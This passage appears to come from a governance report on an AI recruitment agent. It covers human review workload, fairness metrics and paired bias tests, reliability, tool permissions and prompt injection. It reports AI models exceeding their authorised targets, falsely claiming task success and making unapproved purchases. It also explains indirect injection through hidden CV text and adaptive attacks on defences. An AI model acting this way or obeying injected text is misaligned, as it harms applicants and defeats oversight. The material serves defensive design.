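The objection is serious. Under full review, a detection rate of 60% leaves 68 of the 170 wrong rejections undiscovered, even if every recruiter spends the full four minutes on each case. Under targeted review, with 70% of errors borderline, 73 remain undiscovered, including about 48 that no recruiter has seen. Disciplining the recruiter whose name is on one of these letters would punish them for a failure rate that the retailer accepted when it chose the plan.

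McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, responds that the human in the loop needs "a real job". The Act points the same way: Article 26 requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For the retailer, this could mean:

- A workload limit. At four minutes each, a recruiter can review 15 rejections an hour. Any others wait, and the software never sends them because a deadline has passed.
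- The power to say no. A recruiter can hold any rejection without first proving that the agent is wrong, and managers do not reward speed of approval.
- Written guidance on when to override. Gaudeul and colleagues' participants asked for this, and said that in a conflict they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.
- A record of what the screen showed. If it omitted the unreadable certificate, the software company has to answer for the omission.
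- A named manager who accepts the expected misses. The head of recruitment signs for the 68 errors before the reviews begin.

These measures cost money, and a company that mainly wants someone to blame has little reason to pay for them. An auditor can look for signs of this by comparing the number of approvals with the hours available. If two recruiters have a combined 100 hours a year to review 8,500 rejections, each case gets about 42 seconds. The retailer has to provide more time or reduce the agent's role, and until it does, its risk assessment should not count the recruiters' approval as a safeguard.

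## Fairness: measuring and limiting unequal treatment

A recruiter who reviews rejections one at a time may spot an unread certificate but is unlikely to notice that the agent rejects one group more often than another. Each rejection can have a plausible reason, and the pattern appears only in the totals. To turn fairness into a requirement, the retailer has to decide which totals should match, how large a gap it accepts and who acts when the gap is larger. This is hard because the usual measures of fairness conflict.

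### The shortlisting rates

Suppose the year's 10,000 applicants belong to two groups, such as men and women. The agent shortlists 960 of the 6,000 people in group A (16%) and 540 of the 4,000 in group B (13.5%). All the agent's figures, here and below, are assumptions. The selection-rate ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, here 0.84.

Under the four-fifths guideline, which US agencies have used since 1978, a ratio below 0.80 suggests adverse impact on the group with the lower rate. The agent's ratio is above 0.80, and would still be just above it if the agent had shortlisted 27 fewer people from group B.

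A significance test gives a less comfortable result. If both groups had the same 15% chance of making the shortlist, luck would still produce some gap. The z-value expresses the actual gap as a multiple of the typical gap from luck:

z = (0.16 − 0.135) / √(0.15 × 0.85 × (1/6,000 + 1/4,000)) ≈ 3.4

Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about six times in 10,000. The ratio measures how big the difference is, and the z-value measures how hard it is to explain by chance. A ratio that shows a large difference can also come with a small z-value. If a single shop shortlists 10 of 60 applicants from group A and 4 of 40 from group B, the ratio is only 0.60, but z is about 0.9, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

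Neither figure explains the gap. Applicants in group B may have less of the required experience, or the agent may be misreading their certificates.

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) notes that EU and Spanish law contain no numerical threshold like the American one. EU equality law prohibits indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. A European retailer therefore can't use a ratio of 0.84 as a defence, and a ratio of 0.79 would not automatically be unlawful. Even in the United States, the threshold is only a benchmark. If a selection procedure has adverse impact, the US guidelines require evidence that it is valid for the job, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*.

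### Three measures that conflict

The selection-rate ratio takes no account of who is qualified. Two other common measures do:

- Equal error rates: the agent wrongly rejects the same share of qualified applicants in each group, and wrongly shortlists the same share of unqualified ones.
- Calibration: the same score, or the same result, means the same chance of being qualified in each group.

The trouble starts when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of qualified applicants. In this small example, the agent makes errors at the same rate in both groups:

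| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and shortlisted (80%) | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted (20%) | 10 | 16 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| Share of the shortlist that is qualified | 80% | 50% |

The error rates match, but the selection-rate ratio is 0.64, and shortlisted applicants from group B are much less likely to be qualified than those from group A. If *p* is a group's base rate, and *t* and *f* are the shares of its qualified and unqualified applicants whom the agent shortlists, then the qualified share of the group's shortlisted applicants is *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *t* and *f* are the same in both groups, this share rises with *p* unless *f* is zero.

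An agent that made no errors would have equal error rates and perfect calibration. It would also shortlist the 50 qualified people from group A and the 20 from group B, a ratio of 0.40. To equalise the selection rates, it would have to shortlist unqualified people or reject qualified ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about models in general, that equal selection rates reduce accuracy when base rates differ.

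### Which measure suits hiring

For the recruitment agent, the most important measure is the share of qualified applicants it wrongly rejects. Wrongly rejecting someone can deprive them of a job for good, which is worse than the retailer holding an unnecessary interview. The selection-rate ratio is still useful as a warning sign because it can be calculated without judging who was qualified. Such judgments may be biased, for example if managers have always regarded career breaks as a weakness. Calibration checks whether a given score, such as 60 points, means the same thing in both groups. If it does not, a single cut-off score is hard to defend.

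Suppose experts judge all 1,500 shortlisted applicants qualified and find that the 170 people wrongly rejected in the previous section comprise 80 from group A and 90 from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 1,040 of 6,000 (17.3%) | 630 of 4,000 (15.8%) |
| Wrongly rejected | 80 | 90 |
| Share of the qualified wrongly rejected | 7.7% | 14.3% |

A qualified person in group B is nearly twice as likely to be wrongly rejected. If the agent made no errors, the ratio would rise from 0.84 to 0.91, and the gap in shortlisting rates would shrink from 2.5 to about 1.6 percentage points. Its errors therefore explain a little over a third of the gap. The rest comes from the base rates, or from how the experts define "qualified".

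The retailer would rarely have such complete data. It learns how well people work only if it hires them, and a review of 1,000 random rejections would find about 20 errors, too few to compare two groups. An easier method is to have experts choose 200 clearly qualified applications from each group and run them through the agent. At the rates above, the agent would wrongly reject about 15 from group A and 29 from group B, a difference just large enough to distinguish from chance.

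The retailer's senior managers should choose the measure and the acceptable gap, after hearing from applicants' representatives and an employment lawyer, because they answer for the hiring decisions and the choice is political as well as technical. The software company's engineers can show how each option would change the shortlist, but they shouldn't make the choice themselves by leaving a default value in the code.

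### Where an agent can treat people unequally

An agent can score people fairly and still treat them unequally before or after scoring. Galdón-Clavell audited about 497,000 records from Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, where staff used a commercial platform to search for candidates and then chose a shortlist by hand. The overall results looked fair, with women making up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired.

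Gaps appeared in the stages in between. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the shortlisting rate was 7.4% for women and 9.5% for men, a ratio of 0.79. For full-time jobs the ratio was 0.76. The records included no one aged 55 or over, though this group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The platform let staff filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters or keywords they used. Galdón-Clavell therefore could not tell whether the platform, the staff or the mix of candidates caused the gaps. The data also did not include candidates' qualifications, so some of the differences may have had legitimate reasons.

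An agent does the work of both the platform and the staff, and adds some steps of its own:

| Part of the run | How unequal treatment could arise | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Search queries | The agent searches old applications for "young, dynamic team player" | Who appears in the results, and who drops out |
| Tool choice | It opens every attachment for some applicants but only the form for others | Tool calls and documents read |
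| Memory | It remembers that a candidate from one district missed an interview, and trusts the next one less | Scores with memory on and off |
| Follow-up questions | It asks people with foreign names for extra proof | Number and type of requests |
| Scheduling | It offers some people only early slots or short notice | Number, time and notice of slots |

Memory is the least familiar of these. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes how an agent can make a single mistaken inference about someone, such as "likely low income", and reuse it in every later interaction with them. Because no official record contains the inference, the person can hardly ask for a correction. In tests of general-purpose agents, *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that even truthful memories from unrelated tasks changed the details of tool calls.

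Follow-up questions can be unfair even when the final decisions are equal, because providing extra proof takes time and some applicants give up. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) let models indicate whether more information was needed before a hiring decision. One model, Haiku, did so in 17% of cases with Black women's names and in 8% to 13% of cases in the other groups, but with 60 decisions per group, chance could explain the difference.

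### Paired tests over the whole run

A paired test uses copies of an application that differ only in a protected trait, usually signalled by the name. For the recruitment agent, it would go like this:

1. The software company picks 500 past applications and removes the personal details.
2. It makes two copies of each, one with a typical group A name and one with a group B name, and draws on many names so that no single one decides the result.
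3. It runs every copy separately through the complete agent, connected to a test database, calendar and mailbox.
4. It compares the action logs at every stage in the table above, as well as the scores and decisions.
5. It repeats some runs with identical copies to see how much the agent varies by itself.

Only pairs with different outcomes provide evidence about bias. If 30 of the 500 pairs differ, and the group A copy does better in 21 of them, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. A 16 to 14 split would be no sign of bias, although the agent would still be unreliable for those 30 applicants.

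Tests like this are easy to get wrong. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs of the same application. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they interpreted as discrimination. But the gap between the highest and lowest of six random numbers is, on average, about 2.25 times the gap between two random numbers if the noise is normally distributed, so the mismatched comparison produced almost all of the effect. Comparing the spread across six groups with the spread across six repeated runs corrects the error.

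The form of the question also affects the measured bias. *Beyond the Name* (2026) had models choose between two matched résumés. When they had to pick one, they mostly chose the first, and the selection-rate ratio for one comparison was 0.39, which looked like severe discrimination. This apparent discrimination disappeared when the models could declare a tie. Testers should therefore have the agent make decisions in the same form it uses at work.

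Models also recognise when they are being tested. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran showed models several copies of one application side by side and later asked what the request had been for. In 89% of cases, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias. The figure fell to 2% when the comparison was hidden among applications of varying quality. Running each copy separately avoids the most obvious clue, which is the copies appearing together.

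A finding of no bias means little unless the test could have detected bias. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disadvantages in rankings of four people. They measured a disadvantage of half a position almost exactly, but could not reliably detect one of a tenth of a position. The software company can do the same by secretly subtracting a few points from one group's scores and checking whether its testers detect the change.

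These methods lead to three requirements for the agent:

| | F1: shortlisting | F2: missed candidates | F3: paired runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Ratio and z-value over 12 months | Wrong rejections among 200 qualified applications per group | Differences between the copies in 500 pairs |
| Threshold | Ratio of at least 0.80 and z below 2 | Gap of at most 3 percentage points | No split that chance would produce less than 5% of the time |
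| Owner | Head of recruitment | Head of recruitment | Product manager at the software company |
| Response to failure | Find the stage where the gap arises | Recruiters review every rejection in full | Hold the release |

The agent passes one half of F1 and fails the other, so the head of recruitment has to investigate. F3 compares several stages at once. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, about one would fail by chance, so a single failure should be checked on a fresh set of pairs before anyone redesigns the agent.

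### What experiments have found

Researchers have published many paired tests of language models as recruiters, with mixed results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) adapted a well-known field experiment on American employers and asked models whether to invite each applicant to a phone screening. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) had models estimate salaries, recommend jobs and write assessments. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested names associated with race, ethnicity and Indian castes.

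| Experiment | Sample | Result for equal qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 14 models, 24,024 pairs each for race | From 2.1 points in favour of White names to 3.0 points in favour of Black names |
| Keita and colleagues | 5 models, 2,484 résumés in 12 versions | Salary estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men |
| Morla and colleagues | 4 models, 7,909 decisions on hiring, loans and medical triage | Small differences in 4 of 14 hiring set-ups, with White men's names scoring lowest by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 |
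| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 models, 40,726 requests in the same three fields | None of 36 planned comparisons significant |
| Roy and colleagues | 4 models, 210 résumés for 14 jobs | Little or no difference by name |

The model's age explains part of the conflict. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, only GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White applicants. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black applicants and four showed no clear gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. The researchers suspect that developers' efforts to remove one bias produced the opposite one. An opposite bias would still be unequal treatment. If a group has 4,000 applicants a year, a three-point gap affects 120 of them.

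The age of the models does not fully explain why results differ between studies, because Gao and colleagues and Vohra and Ravikiran both tested Qwen3.5. Gao and colleagues found a one-point gap in favour of Black names in that model. Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear gap when they pooled results from five models, but pooling can hide a small effect in one model.

Which gender a model favours can also depend on the task. GPT-4o-mini favoured women in Gao and colleagues' screening test but estimated lower salaries for them in a test by Keita and colleagues, who used mostly older models. At first, they also described the men with words such as "decisive" and the women with words such as "empathetic". When they used the same words for both, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting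 as a senior expert.

Context can produce much larger effects. In a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks, which Keita and colleagues summarise, simple instructions against bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details. Interview rates were then up to 12 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language in a job advert led models to favour non-White candidates, while phrases about cultural fit led them to favour White ones.

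A published result for the same model is therefore weak evidence of how the retailer's agent will behave with the retailer's own adverts. These experiments also mostly tested single decisions. Morla and colleagues set out to study agents, but no tool actually ran, so their results don't show whether bias grows or shrinks over a run of 12 steps.

### Reducing the gap

Telling a model to ignore gender is the easiest measure and one of the weakest. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models in a Japanese setting and found that all of them kept favouring women despite such an instruction. Removing the names nearly eliminated the effect. In the recruitment agent, ordinary software can replace the name, photo and pronouns with a number before the model scores an application, and put the name back when the agent writes the letter.

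Other details, such as schools, languages and memberships, can still reveal a person's background. Removing all of them would also remove qualifications. It is often more useful to look for the job requirement or scoring rule that causes the gap, and to ask whether the job needs it.

Suppose the software company finds that the agent still counts part-time work as half the experience of full-time work. After the company corrects this, the agent shortlists 10 more people from group A and 50 more from group B, all of them qualified. The ratio rises to 0.91 and z falls to 1.9. The agent now wrongly rejects 6.7% of qualified people in group A and 6.3% in group B. The retailer has to hold 60 more interviews, but it has not given anyone extra points for belonging to a group.

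The simplest way to limit unequal treatment caused by an agent's memory is to erase the memory after each application. If the agent must remember something, a second model can check each stored entry and attach a warning to biased ones, as *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) proposes. The second model may also be biased, so erasing is safer. For scheduling, the calendar tool can offer every candidate the same list of free slots.

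### Bias standards and Article 10

ISO/IEC TS 12791, a technical specification from 2024, describes ways to treat unwanted bias throughout the life of a machine-learning system. It covers classification (sorting cases into categories) and regression (predicting numbers). The agent's scores and its choice between interview and rejection fit that description fairly well, but its search queries, follow-up questions and interview times do not. A company following the specification still has to design its own tests for those.

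Nannini and colleagues call bias management critical for recruitment agents, but prEN 18283, the draft European standard on bias, was still a confidential working document in early 2026. Until it is finished, providers have to work from Article 10 of the EU AI Act. The article requires them to check their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and correct them. If a system is developed without training a model, these duties apply only to the test data. A software company that rents the model behind its agent might rely on this rule, though it is debatable whether the rule fits an agent built around a trained model. Either way, the job applications it uses for testing need to represent the people who will actually apply.

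### Using sensitive data to find bias

The retailer can't calculate a shortlisting rate for an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it. EU data protection law gives special protection to information about ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other things, but applies its ordinary rules to information about sex and age.

The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use such sensitive data to correct bias. Since July 2026, a new Article 4a has extended the permission to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The European Union gives the reason in the amending regulation's preamble: deployers can cause bias too. The retailer could do so through its job requirements, for instance. The extension permits such testing without requiring it, and it comes with strict conditions:

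- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
- Technical measures limit any reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- Nobody outside the organisation receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
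- Its records explain why the use was strictly necessary.

Because of the first condition, the retailer should start with paired tests, which need only invented names. Paired tests cannot reveal a gap that comes from real differences between applications, such as one caused by the rule on part-time work. If the retailer suspects such a gap between ethnic groups, it could invite applicants to answer a voluntary survey, store the answers apart from the applications and never show them to the agent. The permission covers only finding and correcting bias, so the agent may not use the answers to rank anyone.

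Voluntary answers will be incomplete. In the Barcelona records, 24% of entries lacked the candidate's gender and 14.5% lacked the country of origin. If rejected applicants are less willing to answer than successful ones, the rates will be wrong. The retailer should at least compare how many people in each category responded.

The ban on sharing also keeps the retailer's survey answers from the software company, which controls the scoring and can repair the agent. The retailer can calculate the rates itself and pass on only the totals, such as 540 of 4,000. If a group has only three applicants, even a total could reveal who they are, so the retailer should leave out groups that small.

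## Robustness: reliability, permissions and resistance to attack

An agent that treats every group of applicants alike may still lose a certificate, book the wrong slot or obey an instruction hidden in a CV. Robustness means an agent keeps working correctly when inputs vary, tools fail or someone tries to manipulate it. No agent always does, so the software company has to measure how often the recruitment agent fails and limit the harm when it does. All figures for this agent are still assumptions.

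### Reliability over a whole run

If each step is right 99% of the time, the rate assumed earlier for six tool calls, a typical run of 12 independent steps has about an 88.6% chance (0.99<sup>12</sup>) of having no errors. Over 10,000 applications, roughly 1,140 runs would contain at least one error. For 99% of runs to be error-free, each step would have to be right about 99.92% of the time (0.99<sup>1/12</sup>), which is one error in about 1,200 steps instead of one in 100.

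Real steps are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the number of bad runs. It overestimates when one fault causes several errors in the same run. At a 1% error rate, the year's 120,000 steps contain 1,200 errors. If each unreadable certificate causes three of these errors, by spoiling the extraction, the score and the proposal in one run, and there are no other errors, only 400 runs are affected and 96% are clean.

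The formula also doesn't show faults that many runs share. If a professional body changes the layout of its certificates, the agent may misread every new one it receives. The annual average would barely change, but most of the applicants for an accountant's post could lose their chance in the same week. Retrying won't help much, because an agent that can't read a file probably can't read it a minute later either. Two attempts that each fail 1% of the time would both fail once in 10,000 cases only if their failures were independent.

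### Passing once and passing every time

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, usually report the share of tasks an agent completes in a single attempt. Testers can learn more by repeating each task. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all do. An agent that completes a task 90% of the time has a pass@5 of 99.999% but a pass^5 of 59%.

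The recruitment agent is better suited to pass^k than to pass@5, because an applicant gets only one run and its result should not depend on luck. A programmer who can pick the best of five attempts may care about pass@5. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses pass^5 to score a data-analysis benchmark of 80 tasks.

Two agents with the same single-run score can differ greatly in pass^k. Suppose agent A has an 80% chance of completing any given task, while agent B completes the same 80% of tasks every time and always fails the rest. Both score 80% on single runs, but pass^5 is 33% for A and 80% for B. Agent B is easier to use because the company can find out which tasks it fails and assign them to people.

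*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference with a consistency score. The score is the average of (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup> over all tasks, where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Agent A scores 0.36 and agent B scores 1. An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so the score means little without the success rate.

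### How reliable current agents are

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks. It passed 19.3% of attempts. It passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 (13.8% of the 87) all five times. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, it would have passed practically none of them all five times, so the model resembles agent B more than agent A. Even so, whether it passed the other 12 tasks on a given attempt was partly luck.

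Stronger models also vary from run to run. The researchers took public results for five agents on the 66 computing tasks of Terminal-Bench and used the earliest run on each task as the recorded result. In 68 of the 180 recorded passes, the agent did not pass all five runs of the task, including 21 of 43 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 13 of 47 for Claude Opus 5.5. Three further checks covered whether the benchmark's own grading reproduced the score, whether the agent had really worked out the answer, and whether it had falsely claimed success. Only 76 of the 180 passes met all four checks.

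These tasks are much harder than booking an interview, so the percentages don't apply to the recruitment agent. Five runs is also a small sample. When Sediqin and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.6 twice, 25% of the tasks gave unstable results in one round and 46% did in the other, which used 50 of those tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistance and simulated customer service. Newer models were substantially more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. The models coped well when the researchers made tools fail or changed data formats, but rewording an instruction changed many models' results. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can approach a task in more ways.

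The models from autumn 2026 are too new for that comparison. On Terminal-Bench, the share of passes that survived all four checks rose from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 37.8% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 47.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 57.4% for Opus 5.5. This suggests that reliability is improving, though with so few tasks, chance could explain part of either rise.

Sensitivity to wording matters in recruitment because recruiters phrase the same goal differently. "Find five accountants for next week" and "I need an accountant shortlist of five by Monday" should produce the same five people. A suitable requirement would be for the software company to run 500 applications five times each, with different wording each time, and get the same proposal in all five runs for at least 98% of the applications. Recruiters would decide the applications with differing proposals themselves.

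### How large a test has to be

Suppose the retailer wants fewer than one run in 1,000 to send a message to the wrong person. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The company needs enough runs that an agent with a failure rate of 0.1% would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

0.999<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ 2,995

About 3,000 runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A hundred such runs rule out only failure rates above about 3%. An employer could use the same rule, which requires 3/*q* clean runs to rule out a failure rate above *q*, before dropping human review.

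To have a 90% chance of completing the test's 3,000 runs without a failure, the agent would have to fail no more than about once in 28,000 runs. A company that expects an occasional failure can plan from the start for a larger test of about 4,700 runs, which allows one failure.

The main cost of the test is expert review rather than computing. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists the price of GPT-6.2 Astra as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At 25,000 input and 5,000 output tokens a run, 3,000 runs would cost about $1,200. If experts spent four minutes on each result, the review would take 200 hours. The test is therefore most practical for failures that software can detect, such as a message sent to someone other than the applicant.

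The test runs also have to resemble real work. Repeating 30 applications 100 times each would show how consistently the agent handles those 30, but little about how it handles documents missing from that set, such as a Polish certificate or a scanned CV.

### Choosing a model that admits it does not know

Some failures depend on how readily a model guesses, which Artificial Analysis measures with a test of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted ignorance, rather than how often it is wrong overall. The figures below come from three of the firm's pages, including *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

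| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |

Suppose that in 400 of the 10,000 applications, the documents don't show whether a foreign qualification includes the required licence. If the rates carried over, an agent built on the model with a rate of 59% would invent 236 answers and refer the other 164 cases to recruiters. An agent built on the model with a rate of 4% would invent 16 and refer 384. At five minutes each, the extra referrals would take recruiters about 18 hours a year, which is little time to spend to avoid 220 invented answers.

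The rates may not carry over to the agent, because the benchmark tests recall of facts and the agent reads documents. The table is still a reason to test the candidate models on incomplete applications before choosing one. The effort setting can also matter, since Gemini 4 Carbon guessed more at high effort than at medium.

A low rate alone is a poor reason to choose a model, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest in the test, 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score (correct minus wrong answers) of 67, so it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. This means that for more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right, it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The software company can reduce this risk with any model by making the scoring tool reject a qualification unless the agent cites the passage in the application that proves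 it.

### Why permissions belong in the tools

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. Software outside the model should enforce this and the agent's other limits. If a calendar tool has no delete function, the agent cannot use it to delete an event, regardless of the model's inputs or reasoning. Nannini and colleagues treat limiting privileges outside the model as a compliance problem specific to agents.

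Models have become better at respecting limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorised target in 48% of cases without production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra in none. But the recruitment agent's tasks differ from OpenAI's, and even 300 trials without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%. If the agent lacks a function, the company doesn't need to estimate how often the agent would misuse it.

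A permission table turns the limits from the inventory into rules for each tool:

| Tool | The agent may | The tool refuses | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant database, reading | Open the current application | Other applications, searches, exports | 1 application per run |
| Applicant database, writing | Save a score, its reasons and a proposal | Changes to the CV, the applicant's status or earlier scores | 1 record per run |
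| Job requirements and cut-off score | Read those for the current post | Any change | None |
| Calendar | Add an interview in a reserved slot and invite the applicant | Moving or deleting entries | Pause after 20 bookings |
| Email | Write to the applicant about an interview, or save a draft rejection | Sending a rejection, other recipients, attachments | 3 messages per run |
| Professional register | Send a licence number | Any other text | 2 checks per run |
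| Web search, file system, program code | Nothing | Everything | No access |

To test the table, the company can bypass the model and send forbidden requests straight to each tool. Ordinary software returns the same result for the same request, so trying 50 different requests reveals more than repeating one request 3,000 times. Testers should especially look for indirect routes. For example, a calendar tool that blocks requests to move an entry may still let the agent move it by editing its start time.

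### Limiting how far a failure can spread

Credentials that expire limit the harm from theft. The token for one run lets its holder read a single application for ten minutes, so a thief gets at most that application. With a permanent key to the database, a thief could copy all 10,000 applications in a week if reads were capped at 60 an hour, and possibly in minutes if there were no cap.

Spending and rate caps stop an agent that repeats itself. Syed and colleagues describe a loop that makes 10,000 unintended calls to another service. A normal run of the recruitment agent makes six tool calls, so a limit of 20 would leave room for retries and stop such a loop early. A cap on tokens limits the cost of the model. An agent that can buy things needs a separate spending cap. Rabanser and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A payment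 card with a limit of zero would have blocked it.

A staged action separates preparation from execution. For example, an agent scheduling an interview first saves it as provisional. Software then compares the name, date and address with the database, and the calendar tool sends the invitation only if they match. This catches a wrong address before any applicant sees it, without taking a recruiter's time. Irreversible actions also need a person's approval before execution.

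The database keeps the old version of every record so that changes can be undone, and the company regularly restores some records to prove that it can. A sent message can't be undone this way, because a correction does not erase it. If the agent has invited the wrong person to an interview, the retailer can at best apologise and perhaps hold the interview anyway.

Stopping an agent safely takes more than ending its program. Suppose the agent sends a booking request and the calendar does not reply. The agent can't tell whether the booking exists, and a second request might invite the applicant twice. If each booking carries a unique number, the calendar can recognise the repeat and ignore it. A safe stop then works as follows:

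1. The tools refuse new requests from the agent.
2. Each tool completes or reverses the action already under way.
3. The authorisation server cancels the agent's tokens.
4. The email tool holds all waiting messages.
5. The software lists the unfinished applications for a recruiter.

The company should rehearse this at awkward moments, for example between saving a score and saving the proposal.

### Prompt injection

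Prompt injection works because the developer's instructions, the recruiter's goal and the text of a CV all reach the language model as one sequence of words. Syed and colleagues explain that current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. Language models have no boundary as firm as the one in conventional database software, which can keep a command in one field and a name in another so that nothing in the name field ever runs as a command.

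The draft European cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types instructions into the system, from indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions are in content the system reads, such as hidden text in a CV. Agents are especially exposed to the indirect form because their tasks include reading other people's documents. The applicant can add the hidden text without breaking into any system, and the recruiter sees nothing unusual in the CV.

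The retailer could defend itself with a filter that looks for instructions in every CV, but it couldn't simply reject everyone flagged, because most of them might be honest. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 applications contain hidden instructions, and the filter catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of honest applications. It would catch 19 attacks, miss one and flag about 100 honest applicants, who would make up about five in six of those flagged.

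A missed attack is also worse than an ordinary error. A reliability test measures how often the agent fails on a random sample, but an attacker can vary the wording until something works and then share it with others. A filter that stops 95% of last year's attacks may stop none of next month's. For the same reason, 3,000 clean runs are weak evidence of resistance to attack unless skilled testers were trying to break the agent.

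The company should therefore assume that an instruction will sometimes get through, and ask what the agent could then do. Under the permission table, a manipulated agent could give its current applicant too high a score and book an undeserved interview, which might waste an hour of the retailer's time. It could not open other applications, lower a rival's score or send data to a stranger, so it would not leak 10,000 CVs.

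### What defences achieve and what they cost

Early tool-using agents were easy to attack. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which attacks on an agent built on GPT-4 succeeded about one time in four. Newer models do much better. Google reports a 0% success rate for the indirect prompt injection attacks it tried against Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Huxiu's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数* (2026), a Chinese business report.

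Earlier defences with similar scores failed once attackers adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related manipulation. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks tailored to each one succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

A different approach restricts what untrusted text can influence. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system called CaMeL, in which one model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. Another model reads the untrusted documents but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks the source of each piece of data, and checks every tool call against a policy. In the recruitment agent, text from a CV could fill in a field marked "experience"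 but never be used as the address of an email.

The protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents and defences against them, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Tasks are difficult for such a system when the next step depends on the contents of a document, as when a candidate asks the agent by email to propose another date.

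The loss would probably be smaller in recruitment, where most runs follow the same 12 steps, but the company should measure it. It could run 500 ordinary applications with and without the defence and compare completed runs, referrals to recruiters and time taken. Even with CaMeL, a CV can introduce false information. If hidden text makes the reading model report ten years of experience instead of two, the false figure passes through the correct field. A recruiter can discover this only by comparing the score with the document.

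### What the security standards add

The main security documents complement one another. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, based its standard EN 304 223 on a British government code of practice. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025.

| Document | What it adds | What the designer still has to supply |
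|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on individual threats to AI systems | The choice and strength of each control |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline requirements under 13 principles, from design to end of life, with duties for developers, operators and data custodians | Thresholds for a particular agent |
| Draft EN 18282 | Measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, with tests and acceptance criteria | Conventional IT security, and protection against harm without an attacker |
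| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Risks that arise from tools, memory and cooperation between agents | Requirements and tests |

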